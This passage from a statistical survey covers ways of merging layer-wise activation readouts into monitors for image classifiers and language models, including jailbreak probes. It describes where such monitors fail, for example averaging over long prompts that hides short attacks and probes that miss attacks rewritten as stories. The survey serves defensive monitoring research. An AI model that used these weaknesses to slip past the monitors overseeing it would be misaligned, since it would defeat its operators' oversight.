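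Duplicate taps unintentionally change the weights. Suppose that one of eight readouts has an e-value of 40 and the others have 1, for a mean of 5.9. If the team then adds 24 taps that repeat one of the quiet readouts, the mean drops to 2.2, although the monitor has lost no information. Extra taps also weaken Bonferroni, and adding 88 uninformative ones to the eight in the example would raise its result from 0.032 to 0.38. Duplicates of a noisy readout instead raise the mean when that readout gives a false signal, because the signal is counted many times. The mean remains a valid e-value, but it increasingly reflects that one readout.

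Assigning weights to groups of readouts prevents this. In the 96-readout monitor, the deception, cyber and repetition probes could each receive one third of the weight, divided among their 32 layers. If the team later added 64 sparse-autoencoder features that also respond to repetition, weighting every readout equally would cut the cyber probes' share from one third to one fifth. With group weights, the new features would share the third already assigned to repetition. The calibrated maximum needs no adjustment for exact copies, because repeating a reading doesn't change the largest value.

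## What combined monitors of network activations have achieved

Researchers have tested the merging rules mostly on image classifiers. Combining readings from several layers usually detects more unfamiliar images than a single reading near the network's output, but only two of the four main studies also check that a threshold set in advance gives the intended false-alarm rate. Monitors built for language models since 2025 mostly combine evidence over tokens instead, or pass suspicious cases to a second model. Their false-alarm rates vary greatly with the kind of text.

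### Merging the layers of an image classifier

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck", even when the picture fits none of them. Recognising such pictures is called out-of-distribution detection. In a typical experiment, researchers take a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, show it house numbers from the SVHN dataset, and count how many the monitor flags.

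Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, monitored convolutional networks, whose layers consist of many channels that each respond to one kind of visual pattern. Their monitor works in three stages:

1. It takes each channel's highest value anywhere in the image and ranks it among the values from training images of the predicted class. Unusually low values count as suspicious too.
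2. It merges the channel p-values within each layer by Simes's rule and ranks the result again, so that layers with many channels don't dominate.
3. It merges the layer p-values by Fisher's rule and ranks the sum among images held out of training.

Fisher's rule assumes that the layers are independent, but the group found strong correlations between neighbouring layers and, in DenseNet networks, between distant ones as well. The final p-value is still valid because the last ranking compares the sum with sums from real normal images instead of with the chi-squared distribution. However, correlation can reduce detection, and the group suggests that it explains some weaker results on DenseNet.

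The monitor detected an average of 96.4% of unfamiliar images at a 5% false-alarm rate, over 18 combinations of network, normal data and unfamiliar data. The best single reading near the output detected 64.7%, although one from a middle layer might have done better. Swapping the two rules, so that Fisher combined readings within layers and Simes combined the results across layers, lowered detection to 90.1%. This could be because an unfamiliar image disturbs many layers but only a few channels in each, or because channels are strongly correlated. With a random tenth of the channels, the monitor still detected 95.2%, so most channels added little information.

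These figures don't test the guarantee, because the group followed an existing benchmark that sets the threshold on the normal test images themselves. In a separate experiment, the group calibrated the last stage on 800 held-out images per class and checked the p-values on another 200. The p-values were uniformly distributed, as valid p-values should be, and detection hardly changed.

The null hypothesis concerns the class the network predicted, so a normal image can set off an alarm because the network misclassified it. If the network is right on 95% of normal images, the group's bound on the false-alarm rate at a nominal 5% level is 0.95 × 5% + 5% = 9.75%. Testing every class and keeping the largest p-value restores the 5% limit but also makes alarms rarer on unfamiliar images.

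*p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022) reverses the roles of the two errors by taking as its null hypothesis that the network should abstain. At each layer, it finds the stored examples nearest to the input and tests whether one class is closer than the others. It then doubles the average p-value over the layers, which is valid however the p-values depend on each other, and accepts the input only if the result is small. Testing at the 5% level therefore limits how often the method accepts inputs it should refuse, but not how often it refuses normal ones. A strict version could refuse 10% of normal handwritten digits, although the network classified about 99% of such digits correctly.

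The group loosened the procedure, for example by giving later layers more weight, and compared methods at equal acceptance rates instead of at a nominal error level. The validity of the individual p-values is also doubtful, because the tests treat the nearest distances as ordinary samples even though the method selected them for being small.

Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used the ordinary null hypothesis and a rule that tolerates any dependence between scores. For ResNet-34, they combined eleven scores: five Mahalanobis distances, five measures of unusual correlations between channels, and one score from the output. Their rule divides the Simes thresholds by $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1K$, as Hommel's does, and by a further factor that allows for chance variation in the calibration set. If the calibration set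 is large enough, the false-alarm limit holds with high probability for the particular set the operator has drawn.

This protection makes the thresholds strict. For eleven scores, the first factor is 3.02. If the second factor is 2, a value the group calls conservative, a single score can raise an alarm by itself at a 10% limit only if its p-value is 0.15% or less, compared with 0.91% under the Bonferroni correction.

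The group measured the false-alarm rate on two datasets and two networks, and it stayed within the limit every time. For ResNet-34 on SVHN, it came close to the limit, although dividing the Simes thresholds by 3.02 or more should bring the rate down to about a third of the limit if the scores were independent. The rate may have been this high because the group took its 5,000 calibration images from the training data. Scores tend to look more typical for images a network was trained on than for new ones, which would make the p-values of new normal images too small and raise the false-alarm rate.

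Their experiments also show why combining scores helps when nobody knows what will change. For the CIFAR-10 network, scores from layer 4 were more useful for detecting house numbers, while Mahalanobis distances from layers 2, 3 and 5 worked better on three other datasets. A monitor tuned on house numbers to use only layer 4 would have lost much of the signal for the other datasets.

Li and colleagues compared merging rules on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. At each layer, they measured the distance from a new image to its 50th-nearest normal image. With thresholds set to accept 95% of normal images, the last layer alone missed 24.1% of unfamiliar ones. Fisher's rule missed 7.5% and the Cauchy rule 9.5%. The Benjamini–Yekutieli rule missed 10.6%, about three percentage points more than Fisher's, but it is valid under any kind of dependence.

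The gain was much smaller in the one comparison that covered every available layer. On a network with five exits that can each classify the image, the best exit missed 57.1% of unfamiliar images, while Fisher's rule missed 50.8%. Comparing a combination only with the last layer can therefore overstate the benefit of merging, because part of the gain may come from including one better layer.

| Study | Normal data | Rule | Normal inputs flagged | Unfamiliar inputs flagged by the combination | Flagged by a single reading | False-alarm rate checked at a preset level? |
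|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haroush and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN | Simes, then Fisher | 5% | 96.4% | 64.7%, best late reading | yes, in a separate test |
| Dziedzic and colleagues | handwritten digits | twice the mean | 4.4% | 82–83% | 80–93%, output confidence | no |
| Magesh and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | corrected Simes thresholds | 10% | 97–98% | 83–91%, next-to-last layer | yes |
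| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Fisher | 5% | 92.5% | 75.9%, last layer | no |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-100, five exits | Fisher | 5% | 49.2% | 42.9%, best exit | no |

The rows use different test images, so they can't be used to rank the methods. But they show that combining readouts can perform worse than using a simple one. In the experiment on handwritten digits, the network's own confidence flagged 93% of clothing pictures, while the combined method flagged 83%.

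Many papers in this field also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal one. AUROC depends only on how the scores are ordered, so it can be high even if the operator's threshold produces far too many false alarms. It can also favour a method that misses more abnormal inputs at a given false-alarm rate. In the ResNet-18 experiment, the Cauchy rule had a higher AUROC than Fisher's (97.8% against 96.9%) but missed more unfamiliar images at the 5% false-alarm rate.

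Haroush's group found that giving the final layer more weight improved detection when the unfamiliar images resembled the normal ones. For language models, the hard cases are often close to normal traffic, since an attacker's request may differ from a legitimate security question by a few words. The best way to combine layers may therefore be different for language models than for image tests that contrast house numbers with animals, which look nothing alike.

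### Searching for an unusual group of units

Fisher's rule adds up evidence from every unit, while Bonferroni's uses only the most extreme one. Subset scanning searches for a group of units that are unusual together, and nobody has to specify the group beforehand. Skyler Speakman, Celia Cintas, Miriam Rateike and their co-authors have applied this method to neural-network activations.

The method first converts each unit's activation to a p-value. For a group of $N$ units, let $N_\alpha$ be the number with p-values of at most $\alpha$. Chance alone would produce about $N\alpha$ of them, so one possible score is the standardised excess:

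$$\frac{N_\alpha - N\alpha}{\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)}}$$

The scan searches for the group of units with the highest score, often over several values of $\alpha$. A layer of 1,000 units has about $10^{301}$ possible groups, but for a given group size, the units with the smallest p-values always score highest. The scan can therefore sort the units by p-value and check only 1,000 groups, one of each size.

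Such a search will find a high-scoring group even on normal text. Among 1,000 units, about 10 have p-values of 0.01 or less by chance. A group made up of those 10 has a score of 31, which would be overwhelming evidence if someone had chosen the group in advance. If an attack raised the number of units with such low p-values to 30, the score would be 54. An operator can distinguish the attack from chance only by calibrating the highest score of the whole search on normal responses, as with the maximum of 96 readouts. Even then, the alarm applies to the search as a whole and doesn't establish that any particular unit in the group has changed.

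### Long prompts and the maximum over tokens

Language-model monitors often avoid merging p-values. Anthropic's best-performing jailbreak probe, for example, learned one set of weights over all layers and produced a single score. An operator can calibrate such a score like any other readout, without correcting for the number of layers. But the weights reflect the attacks in the training data, so a layer that responds only to a new kind of attack may have little influence on the score.

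The Gemini probes use even less of the network, only one layer in the middle of the model. Kramár and colleagues list the lack of a comparison with all-layer probes as a limitation. They combined evidence from different tokens, and their choice of method had a large effect on long prompts. The harmless long prompts in their test were mostly computer code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens, while the probes below were trained only on short prompts.

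| How the probe combines tokens | False alarms on harmless long prompts | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Average weighted by learned importance | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Highest token score from each of 20 scorers, added up | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average over 10 neighbouring tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% |

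Averaging scores over the whole prompt hides a short attack among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Taking the highest score finds the attack but gives each harmless token a chance to raise a false alarm. The 20-scorer probe fired on 1.1% of ordinary short prompts and 82% of long ones, which is roughly the chance of at least one false alarm across about 150 independent short prompts. Length may not be the only cause, because the long prompts also contained whole code repositories. The last method in the table, which the group selected for further tests, requires high scores over several neighbouring tokens, so a single high-scoring token has less effect.

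The selected probe's errors also varied with the type of prompt. It fired on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless security questions, and it missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The overall false-alarm rate of such a monitor therefore depends on how often users ask security questions.

The group chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates on validation data, rather than to meet a fixed false-alarm rate. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. The validation data contained no long prompts, so this procedure could not detect the problem with the 20-scorer probe before testing.

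### A thousand classifiers with simple rules

GateWatch combines layers and tokens more explicitly. Spanioli and David built its rules from sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B, an open model with 42 layers. Their classifiers averaged 72.8% accuracy when limited to the last token at layer 20, 77.1% when they could use the last token at every layer, and 79.3% when they could also use earlier tokens. Only 2.7% of the features in the final rules came from layer 20, the one layer that the study's comparison probes read.

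Accuracy does not determine the false-alarm rate. If half the examples are positive, 80% accuracy could mean 20% false alarms and 20% misses, or 5% false alarms and 35% misses. The test with 1,000 simultaneous classifiers included synthetic ones and measured only the overhead of running them, so it doesn't provide a false-alarm rate either. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% each, 1,000 independent classifiers would raise at least one false alarm on 63% of normal responses.

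For each feature, GateWatch can record whether it fired at the last token, anywhere in the text, or at least twice. Checking whether it fired anywhere is another maximum over tokens. Suppose a feature fires independently on 1 normal token in 1,000. In a 500-token text, it has a 39% chance of firing at least once and a 9% chance of firing at least twice. In a 5,000-token text, those chances rise to 99% and 96%, so requiring a second firing hardly helps. The required count would have to grow with the length of the text, or apply only within a window of fixed length.

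### Votes and consecutive flags

Requiring readouts to agree seems a natural way to reduce false alarms, and Spanioli and David report that majority votes among their classifiers can improve accuracy. A vote reduces false alarms less when the readouts make mistakes on the same responses. Suppose each readout in the 96-readout monitor fires on 1% of normal responses, and an alarm requires at least three to fire. If the readouts are independent, this requirement lowers the false-alarm rate from 62% to 7%. If blocks of four neighbouring layers always fire together, the rate stays at 21%, because every false alarm already involves at least four readouts.

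A simple limit holds under any dependence. With $n$ readouts that each fire on a share $p$ of normal responses, the expected number of votes is $np$. Every false alarm uses at least $k$ votes, so

$$P(\text{at least } k \text{ votes}) \le \frac{np}{k}$$

For three votes out of 96, the limit is 32%. For a majority of 49, it is just under 2%, so a majority vote can have nearly twice the false-alarm rate of each voter. Voting also misses attacks that only one or two readouts detect. As with other merging rules, an operator can calibrate the vote directly by counting the votes on each normal response and choosing $k$ from the highest counts.

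Requiring several consecutive flags before raising an alarm amounts to voting across tokens, and it has the same weakness. If a probe flagged 1% of normal tokens independently, a 500-token reply would have only about a 0.05% chance of containing three flags in a row. But activation scores change gradually, so one flag makes the next more likely. If a flagged token has an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the overall rate is still 1%, the average reply contains about one burst of flags, and 64% of bursts last at least three tokens. Almost half of normal replies would then raise an alarm.

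Requiring a longer run of flagged tokens would lower that rate, but it would also delay every real alarm and miss attacks that affect only a few tokens. Engineers should choose the run length based on how long bursts last on normal text, which they can measure. The average share of flagged tokens is not enough to set the length, because it was 1% in both cases.

### A cheap screen and a costlier check

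With two stages, a false alarm requires both to make a mistake on the same response:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = P(\text{first wrong}) \times P(\text{second wrong} \mid \text{first wrong})$$

Multiplying the two stages' error rates gives the correct combined rate only if their errors are independent. This is unlikely, because Kramár's group found that both stages wrongly flagged harmless security questions far more often than ordinary short prompts. The selected probe fired on 6.7% of the security questions and 0.7% of the short prompts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger and slower classifier, the rates were 14.1% and 0.3%.

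In a million harmless prompts, of which 1% are security questions, the probe would flag 0.76% and Flash 0.44%. Multiplying these rates predicts that 33 prompts would be flagged by both. Calculating the overlap separately for ordinary prompts and security questions gives 21 and 95, or about 115 in total with rounding, more than three times the prediction. This calculation still assumes that the classifiers' errors are independent within each group. If both react to the same phrases, the total will be higher, and the only certain upper limit is the roughly 4,400 prompts that Flash flags.

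The Gemini system can also raise false alarms without any review, because it counts every prompt that scores above the upper of its two thresholds as an attack. Prompts that score between the thresholds go to the larger model. If 0.1% of harmless prompts score above the upper threshold and 8% score between the two, the overall false alarm rate is 0.1% plus 8% of the larger model's error rate on the harmless prompts it receives. That is about 0.12% if the larger model errs on 0.3% of those prompts, and about 1.2% if it errs on 14.1%, as it might when most of them are security questions.

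Kramár and colleagues found that sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. The probe and Flash can therefore correct some of each other's mistakes, even though their errors overlap. When a second stage must confirm every alarm, it can reduce false alarms but can't recover attacks that the first stage missed. If the first stage catches 80% of attacks and the second confirms 90% of those, the system catches 72% of attacks.

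Operators can measure the second stage's error rate directly by running it on normal responses that the first stage has flagged. In Anthropic's test on live traffic, the full system marked about 1 in 110 of the exchanges flagged by the probe for refusal, so the second stage wrongly confirmed at most that share.

An operator can certify such a false-alarm rate by testing the second stage only on normal responses that the first stage flags. Suppose the first stage flags a known 5% of normal responses. If the second stage correctly clears 299 independent flagged ones, the operator can be 95% confident that it wrongly confirms at most 1% of them in general, which limits the overall rate to 0.05%. Collecting 299 flagged responses takes about 6,000 normal ones, roughly as many as certifying 0.05% directly, but the more compute-intensive second-stage model has to process only the 299.

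## Finding which taps raised the alarm: hierarchical testing

A combined alarm is evidence that at least one readout has changed, but it doesn't identify which one, and each readout the monitor then flags could be a false alarm. The simplest methods test every readout individually. Hierarchical methods test the whole model first, then blocks of layers, then single readouts. If the evidence is too weak to single out one readout, they can still report a change somewhere in, for example, layers 17 to 20. Statisticians developed hierarchical methods for fields such as genetics and brain imaging, and no published study appears to have run a full hierarchy of tests on the internals of a language model.

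### Testing all readouts side by side

Holm's procedure sorts the $K$ p-values, multiplies the smallest by $K$, the next by $K-1$ and so on, and flags readouts until a product exceeds the limit $\alpha$. It controls the family-wise error rate under any dependence among the p-values. In the earlier example with eight readouts, the three smallest p-values were 0.004, 0.02 and 0.03, and the others were 0.20 or more. At a 10% limit, Holm flags the first readout, because 8 × 0.004 = 0.032, and stops at the second, because 7 × 0.02 = 0.14.

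In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) compared 24,576 sparse-autoencoder features on correct and incorrect answers, using Holm's correction. The features came from one layer of GPT-2 small, an early open language model. The model was given 300 prompts such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". With this many tests, a 5% limit on the chance of any false positive requires a p-value below about 2 in a million. Although the model made only about 61 mistakes, 146 features passed.

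The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) controls the false discovery rate instead. It compares the $i$-th smallest p-value with $i\alpha/K$, finds the largest $i$ for which the p-value is at or below this threshold, and selects the readouts with the $i$ smallest p-values. For the eight p-values at 10%, the first three thresholds are 0.0125, 0.025 and 0.0375, and BH selects three readouts where Holm selects one. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) argued that a wrong rejection does less harm when it is one of many rejections.

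BH keeps the false discovery rate within its limit if the p-values are independent or have a kind of positive dependence called PRDS. Under PRDS, a higher p-value for an unchanged readout never makes high p-values elsewhere less likely. Probes for one concept at neighbouring layers may well meet this condition, but probes for different concepts may not. Without it, the false discovery rate can grow by a factor of about $\log K$, as *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025) notes. For 96 readouts the factor is 5.15, the same as in Hommel's rule, so a 5% limit becomes about 26%.

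Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced a version that needs no condition on dependence. Their e-BH procedure finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th largest e-value is at least

$$\frac{K}{\alpha k}$$

and names the $k$ readouts with the largest e-values. With 96 readouts and a 5% limit, a single readout needs an e-value of 1,920, but ten readouts need only 192 each.

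*Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) gives a short proof that e-BH keeps the false discovery rate at or below $\alpha K_0/K$ when $K_0$ of the $K$ readouts are unchanged, without assuming independence. If e-BH flags $k$ readouts, each of them has $e_i \ge K/(\alpha k)$, so $1/k \le \alpha e_i/K$. Each unchanged readout that is flagged adds $1/k$ to the share of false flags, so that share is at most $\alpha/K$ times the sum of the e-values of all unchanged readouts. Each of those e-values averages at most one, so averaging both sides gives the bound.

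According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), an analyst can also report a smaller set of $S$ readouts if each has an e-value of at least $K/(S\alpha)$. To report only five of the ten readouts, the analyst would need an e-value of at least 384 for each, rather than 192.

A single response rarely produces e-values that large. The largest in the eight-readout example was 7.9, while e-BH at 10% requires 80 to flag even one readout. e-BH is better suited to evidence accumulated over many responses.

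### Testing sparse-autoencoder features by removing them

In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Khera used e-BH on the internals of GPT-2 small. Khera compared paired runs with and without each feature to test whether the model needs it to choose the right name. Each pair adds to that feature's e-process, so the experimenter can stop at any sample size.

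e-BH selected six of the 89 candidate features with the false discovery rate limited to 5%, so each must have had an e-value of at least 89/(0.05 × 6), or about 297. Five of the six already had published interpretations that fit the task. On an artificial task where Khera knew the right answers, the procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs.

A rival method, Model-X knockoffs, identified none of the 89. It compares each feature with an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no link to the outcome. Khera generated the copies from a normal distribution, which fits sparse features poorly because they are zero on most tokens. The comparison may therefore understate how well knockoffs can perform.

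The 5% limit covers only the 89 candidates. If an experimenter picks candidates from a much larger dictionary because they look promising on the test data, the e-values no longer average at most one. Khera's null hypothesis concerns whether the model needs a feature, while a monitor's concerns whether a readout still behaves as it does on normal traffic. The study supports e-BH as a practical tool for long lists of features but doesn't test it as an alarm.

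### From the whole model to one readout

For the 96-readout monitor, a natural tree has the whole model at the top, then eight blocks of four layers, then the 32 layers, then the 96 readouts. Each group has an *intersection hypothesis*, which states that every readout in the group is behaving normally. If the hypothesis is true for a block, it is true for every layer and readout inside. A single changed readout therefore makes the hypotheses for its layer, its block and the whole model false.

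*Group Inference in High Dimensions with Applications to Hierarchical Testing* (2019) describes two advantages of testing from the top down. The analyst doesn't have to decide beforehand whether to look for blocks or single readouts, because the search continues into smaller groups for as long as the evidence supports it. Testing this way also saves computation, because it skips everything inside a group that shows no sign of change.

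Testing each child of a rejected group at the full 5% level flags too many unchanged groups. Suppose an attack changes readouts in one of a model's eight blocks, and the monitor rejects the hypothesis for the whole model. It then tests each block at 5%. If the tests of the seven unchanged blocks are independent, the monitor wrongly flags at least one of them with probability $1 - 0.95^7$, or about 30%. It then tests the layers of each wrongly flagged block.

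Choosing groups because they look suspicious also biases the tests inside them. Benjamini and Bogomolov (2011), in *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses*, calculated the effect when nothing has changed. In one case, an analyst has 100 families of two hypotheses each and selects every family with a p-value below 0.05. The analyst then applies Bonferroni at 5% within each selected family, rejecting hypotheses with p-values below 0.025. On average, 51% of the selected families contain a false rejection, instead of 5%. With 20 families of 100 hypotheses each, almost every family is selected, so the share is 4.9%.

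No method can guarantee a 5% error rate within every selected family. In a simple counterexample from Benjamini and Bogomolov, an analyst selects a family of unchanged readouts only when a test inside it rejects something, so every such selection contains an error. The available methods therefore control either the chance of any false rejection in the whole tree or the average error over the selected families.

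### Levels in proportion to group size

Nicolai Meinshausen's method controls the family-wise error rate over the whole tree. It tests a group of $|C|$ readouts at the level

$$\alpha\,\frac{|C|}{K}$$

and only after rejecting every larger group that contains it. For the 96-readout monitor with a 5% limit, the level is 5% for the whole model, 0.625% for a block of 12 readouts, 0.156% for a layer of three and 0.052% for a single readout.

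The largest groups in the tree that contain only unchanged readouts don't overlap, so their sizes add up to at most $K$ and their levels to at most $\alpha$. The monitor can't reject anything inside one of these groups without first rejecting the group itself, so the chance of any false rejection is at most $\alpha$. This holds however the readouts depend on each other, as long as the test for each group is valid on its own.

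In its basic form, hierarchical testing uses the same significance level for a single readout as the Bonferroni correction, but also requires the tests on that readout's layer, block and model to be significant. It therefore never flags a single readout that Bonferroni would miss. Its advantage is that it can flag a layer or block in which several readouts have each moved a little.

*Hierarchical Testing in the High-Dimensional Setting with Correlated Variables* (Mandozzi and Bühlmann, 2013) extended the method to regressions with more variables than observations. Two nearly identical variables can replace each other in a regression, so the data may show that the pair matters without showing which one does. Overlapping probes avoid this ambiguity because each readout has its own null hypothesis, so the tests can identify both probes when both shift.

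Mandozzi and Bühlmann also use a refinement that gives the last step more power. Suppose a tree splits every group in two and the monitor has correctly rejected a pair of readouts. At least one of the two has changed, so at most one can be a false alarm. The monitor can then test each readout at the level for the pair, which doubles each readout's allowance. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) presents another version of Meinshausen's method that is at least as powerful in every case.

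The calibration set must be large enough for tests at the lowest level of the tree, where a conformal p-value can reach the 0.052% threshold only with at least 1,919 normal responses. Testing blocks at 0.625% requires only 159.

### Closed testing with 16 taps

Closed testing considers every possible group of readouts, including groups that cut across layers and blocks. It names a readout only if a valid test at level $\alpha$ rejects every group that contains it. The unchanged readouts together form one of these groups, and naming any of them requires rejecting that group. This happens with probability at most $\alpha$, so the probability of naming any unchanged readout is also at most $\alpha$.

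Holm's procedure is closed testing with the Bonferroni rule for each group. Hartog and Lei (2026), in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*, develop the same idea for e-values. They give each readout an adjusted e-value, which is the smallest e-value of any group containing it:

$$e_i^* = \min_{I \ni i} e_I$$

At a 5% limit, the method flags a readout when its adjusted e-value is at least 20. One valid choice for $e_I$ is the mean of the e-values in group $I$.

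In one example, a model has 16 taps in four blocks of four, with one readout at each tap. Fifteen taps have an e-value of 1 and the last has 400. The mean e-value is 415/16 = 25.9 for the whole model and 403/4 = 100.8 for the block containing the last tap. Meinshausen's levels of 5%, 1.25% and 0.3125% correspond to e-value thresholds of 20 for the model, 80 for a block and 320 for a tap. All three e-values exceed their thresholds, so the alarm can be traced to the last tap.

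If the last e-value is 310 instead, the mean for the model is 20.3, which still passes. The mean for the block is 78.3, just below 80, so the tree search stops without flagging the block or the tap. Full closed testing with means still flags the tap, because every group containing it has a mean above the required 20. The other taps all have e-values of 1, so adding them to a group lowers its mean, and the smallest mean is the 20.3 for all 16 taps.

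At every level, the tree requires a group's e-values to add up to at least 320. The model passes with 325, but the block fails with 313 because its total leaves out the twelve taps in the other blocks. Closed testing compares the block's mean with 20, and when it adds the other taps to form a larger group, it counts their e-values too. It therefore names the last tap if its e-value is at least 305, while the tree requires 320.

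The advantage depends on the quiet taps' e-values staying near 1. After a long normal period, their accumulated e-values are usually close to zero, so the changed tap would need an e-value of almost 320 under either method.

The choice of method matters more with other patterns of evidence. The table uses a 5% limit for each method, but this is a limit on the false discovery rate for e-BH and on the family-wise error rate for the other two.

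| E-values at the 16 taps | Tree with Meinshausen's levels | Closed testing with means | e-BH |
|---|---|---|---|
| one at 400, the rest at 1 | model, block and tap | the tap | the tap |
| one at 310, the rest at 1 | model only | the tap | none |
| four in one block at 100, the rest at 1 | model and block | the block, but no single tap | the four taps |
| all at 20 | model only | all 16 taps | all 16 taps |

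In the third case, closed testing can't identify any of the four taps individually, because a group made up of one of them and the twelve quiet taps has a mean of only 8.6. It can still identify their block, because every group that contains the whole block has a mean of at least 25.75. An engineer who can tolerate some false identifications learns more from e-BH here.

When closed testing uses the mean e-value of each group, checking one readout among 96 takes only 96 means, even though the readout belongs to $2^{95}$ groups. Among the groups of a given size that contain the readout, the hardest to reject consists of that readout and the others with the smallest e-values, so testing one group of each size is enough. Hartog and Lei give still faster methods.

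E-values can be much weaker than good p-values when the amount of data is fixed in advance. With 16 taps, Holm would name a tap whose p-value is about 0.003, but the calibrator $1/(2\sqrt{p})$ converts that p-value to an e-value of only 9. Holm is therefore the better choice for a single response.

### Naming taps at any time

The guarantee of closed testing also holds when the monitor updates the e-values after every response and may name a tap at any moment. Each tap has an e-process, and each group's process is the mean of its taps' processes. A mean of e-processes is itself an e-process if all of them are valid given the joint history. Let $\mathcal{H}_0$ be the group of all taps that never change. At every time $t$ and for every tap $i$ in that group,

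$$e^*_{i,t} \le e_{\mathcal{H}_0,t}$$

because $\mathcal{H}_0$ is one of the groups over which the method takes the minimum. If any unchanged tap ever reaches 20, the process for $\mathcal{H}_0$ has reached 20 as well. By Ville's inequality, that happens with probability at most 5% over the whole run. The engineer doesn't need to know which taps belong to $\mathcal{H}_0$, and there is no extra correction for the number of taps or looks.

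A tap that has passed the threshold can stay on the list even if its e-value later falls. But an engineer can't average the taps' highest e-values if those peaks occurred at different moments. Recognizing each peak as it happened would have required knowing the future, and the maximum of an e-process is not generally an e-value. Hartog and Lei show that using the peaks is approximately valid for small limits when the processes are independent, which is unlikely for taps in one transformer.

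E-values also allow an operator to choose the error limit $\hat\alpha$ after seeing the evidence. Suppose the penalty is $1/\hat\alpha$ if an unchanged tap's adjusted e-value reaches $1/\hat\alpha$, and zero otherwise. Falsely naming a tap at the 1% level then carries five times the penalty of doing so at the 5% level. Hartog and Lei prove that the average penalty is at most one. Holm's procedure with p-values lacks this guarantee, and they give an example in which its average penalty is infinite.

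### Controlling the share of false names in a tree

Limiting the chance of even one false name is often too strict for exploratory work, as Bogomolov and Peterson (2021) point out. An analyst can instead limit the share of names that are false, but must first decide which names in the tree to count. Suppose a monitor names the model, two blocks, one layer and two readouts, and one of the blocks is a mistake with nothing named inside it. The false share is one in six over the whole tree, one in two among the blocks and zero among the readouts. If the analyst counts only the most detailed finding on each branch, it is one in three.

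Yekutieli (2008), in *Hierarchical False Discovery Rate–Controlling Methodology*, applied BH to each family of siblings at the same level $q$, and tested a family only after rejecting its parent. If the test statistics are independent, the false discovery rate over the whole tree is approximately

$$q \times \frac{F + D}{D + 1}$$

where $F$ is the number of families tested and $D$ the number of discoveries. Every tested family except the top one needs a rejected parent, so $F$ is at most $D + 1$ and the expression stays below $2q$. The full bound has another factor of 1.44. *Incorporating Phylogenetic Information in Microbiome Differential Abundance Studies Has No Effect* reports that a software package for the method had omitted this factor.

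The method also requires independence between levels, according to *Identifying significant gene‐environment interactions using a combination of screening testing*, which applied it to genetic data. A monitor violates this requirement if it computes a block's p-value from the same readouts it later tests one by one. Engineers could test blocks on one set of responses and readouts on a later set, but the change might be gone by the second set. Lynch and Guo (2016) developed alternatives for positive dependence and for dependence within blocks. *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (2018) shows how to control the share of false findings among the most detailed ones under PRDS.

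Benjamini and Bogomolov's correction is easier to apply. An analyst who selects $R$ of $m$ families tests within each selected family at level $Rq/m$ instead of $q$. With two of eight blocks selected and a 5% target, the level within each is 1.25%. The method controls the expected average error over the selected families if the families are independent, for most common ways of selecting them. If the analyst uses Bonferroni or BH within each family, PRDS across all p-values is also sufficient for this control, given a further mild condition on the selection.

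Averaging the false share over families can hide many false discoveries. In one of their examples, 36 selected families each contain one correct discovery, and four others each contain five correct and five false ones. The false share averages 5% across families, but 20 of the 76 discoveries, or 26%, are false. An engineer who studies one block at a time may prefer the average, while someone who checks all flagged readouts from one list needs the overall share.

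TreeBH extends this correction to any number of levels. Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues (2017), in *Testing hypotheses on a tree*, start with BH on the top families and multiply the level by the proportion of siblings rejected at each step down. Suppose that the monitor names two of eight blocks and, inside one of them, one of four layers. It then applies BH to the three readouts in that layer at

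$$5\% \times \frac{2}{8} \times \frac{1}{4} = 0.31\%$$

A single readout needs a p-value of about 0.10% or less, twice the Bonferroni threshold for 96 readouts. TreeBH controls a weighted average of the share of rejections that are false at each level of the tree. A family gets less weight when the monitor has rejected many groups alongside that family's ancestors.

If the analyst computes each group's p-value by Simes's rule and uses the same target at every level, TreeBH always rejects at least one child of each group it rejects, so every rejected block can be traced to a readout. Under these settings, PRDS among the readouts' p-values is enough for the guarantee. A stricter variant allows any dependence but divides the level by a further factor (5.15 for these readouts) and needs a more conservative rule for the group p-values. Bogomolov and colleagues consider this variant unnecessary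 for many kinds of dependence found in practice, but their simulations imitated genetic data, so this advice still needs testing on transformer activations.

| Procedure | What it controls | Dependence it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Holm | chance of any false readout | any |
| BH | share of false readouts | independence or PRDS |
| e-BH | share of false readouts | any |
| Meinshausen's levels | chance of any false group or readout | any, if each group test is valid |
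| Closed testing | chance of any false group or readout | any, if each group test is valid |
| Yekutieli's hierarchical FDR | share of false discoveries in the tree, up to a constant factor | independence, including between levels |
| Benjamini–Bogomolov | average error over selected families | independent families, or PRDS with Bonferroni or BH inside them |
| TreeBH | weighted average false share at each level | PRDS with Simes and equal targets; any in the strict variant |

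### Weak signals and badly drawn trees

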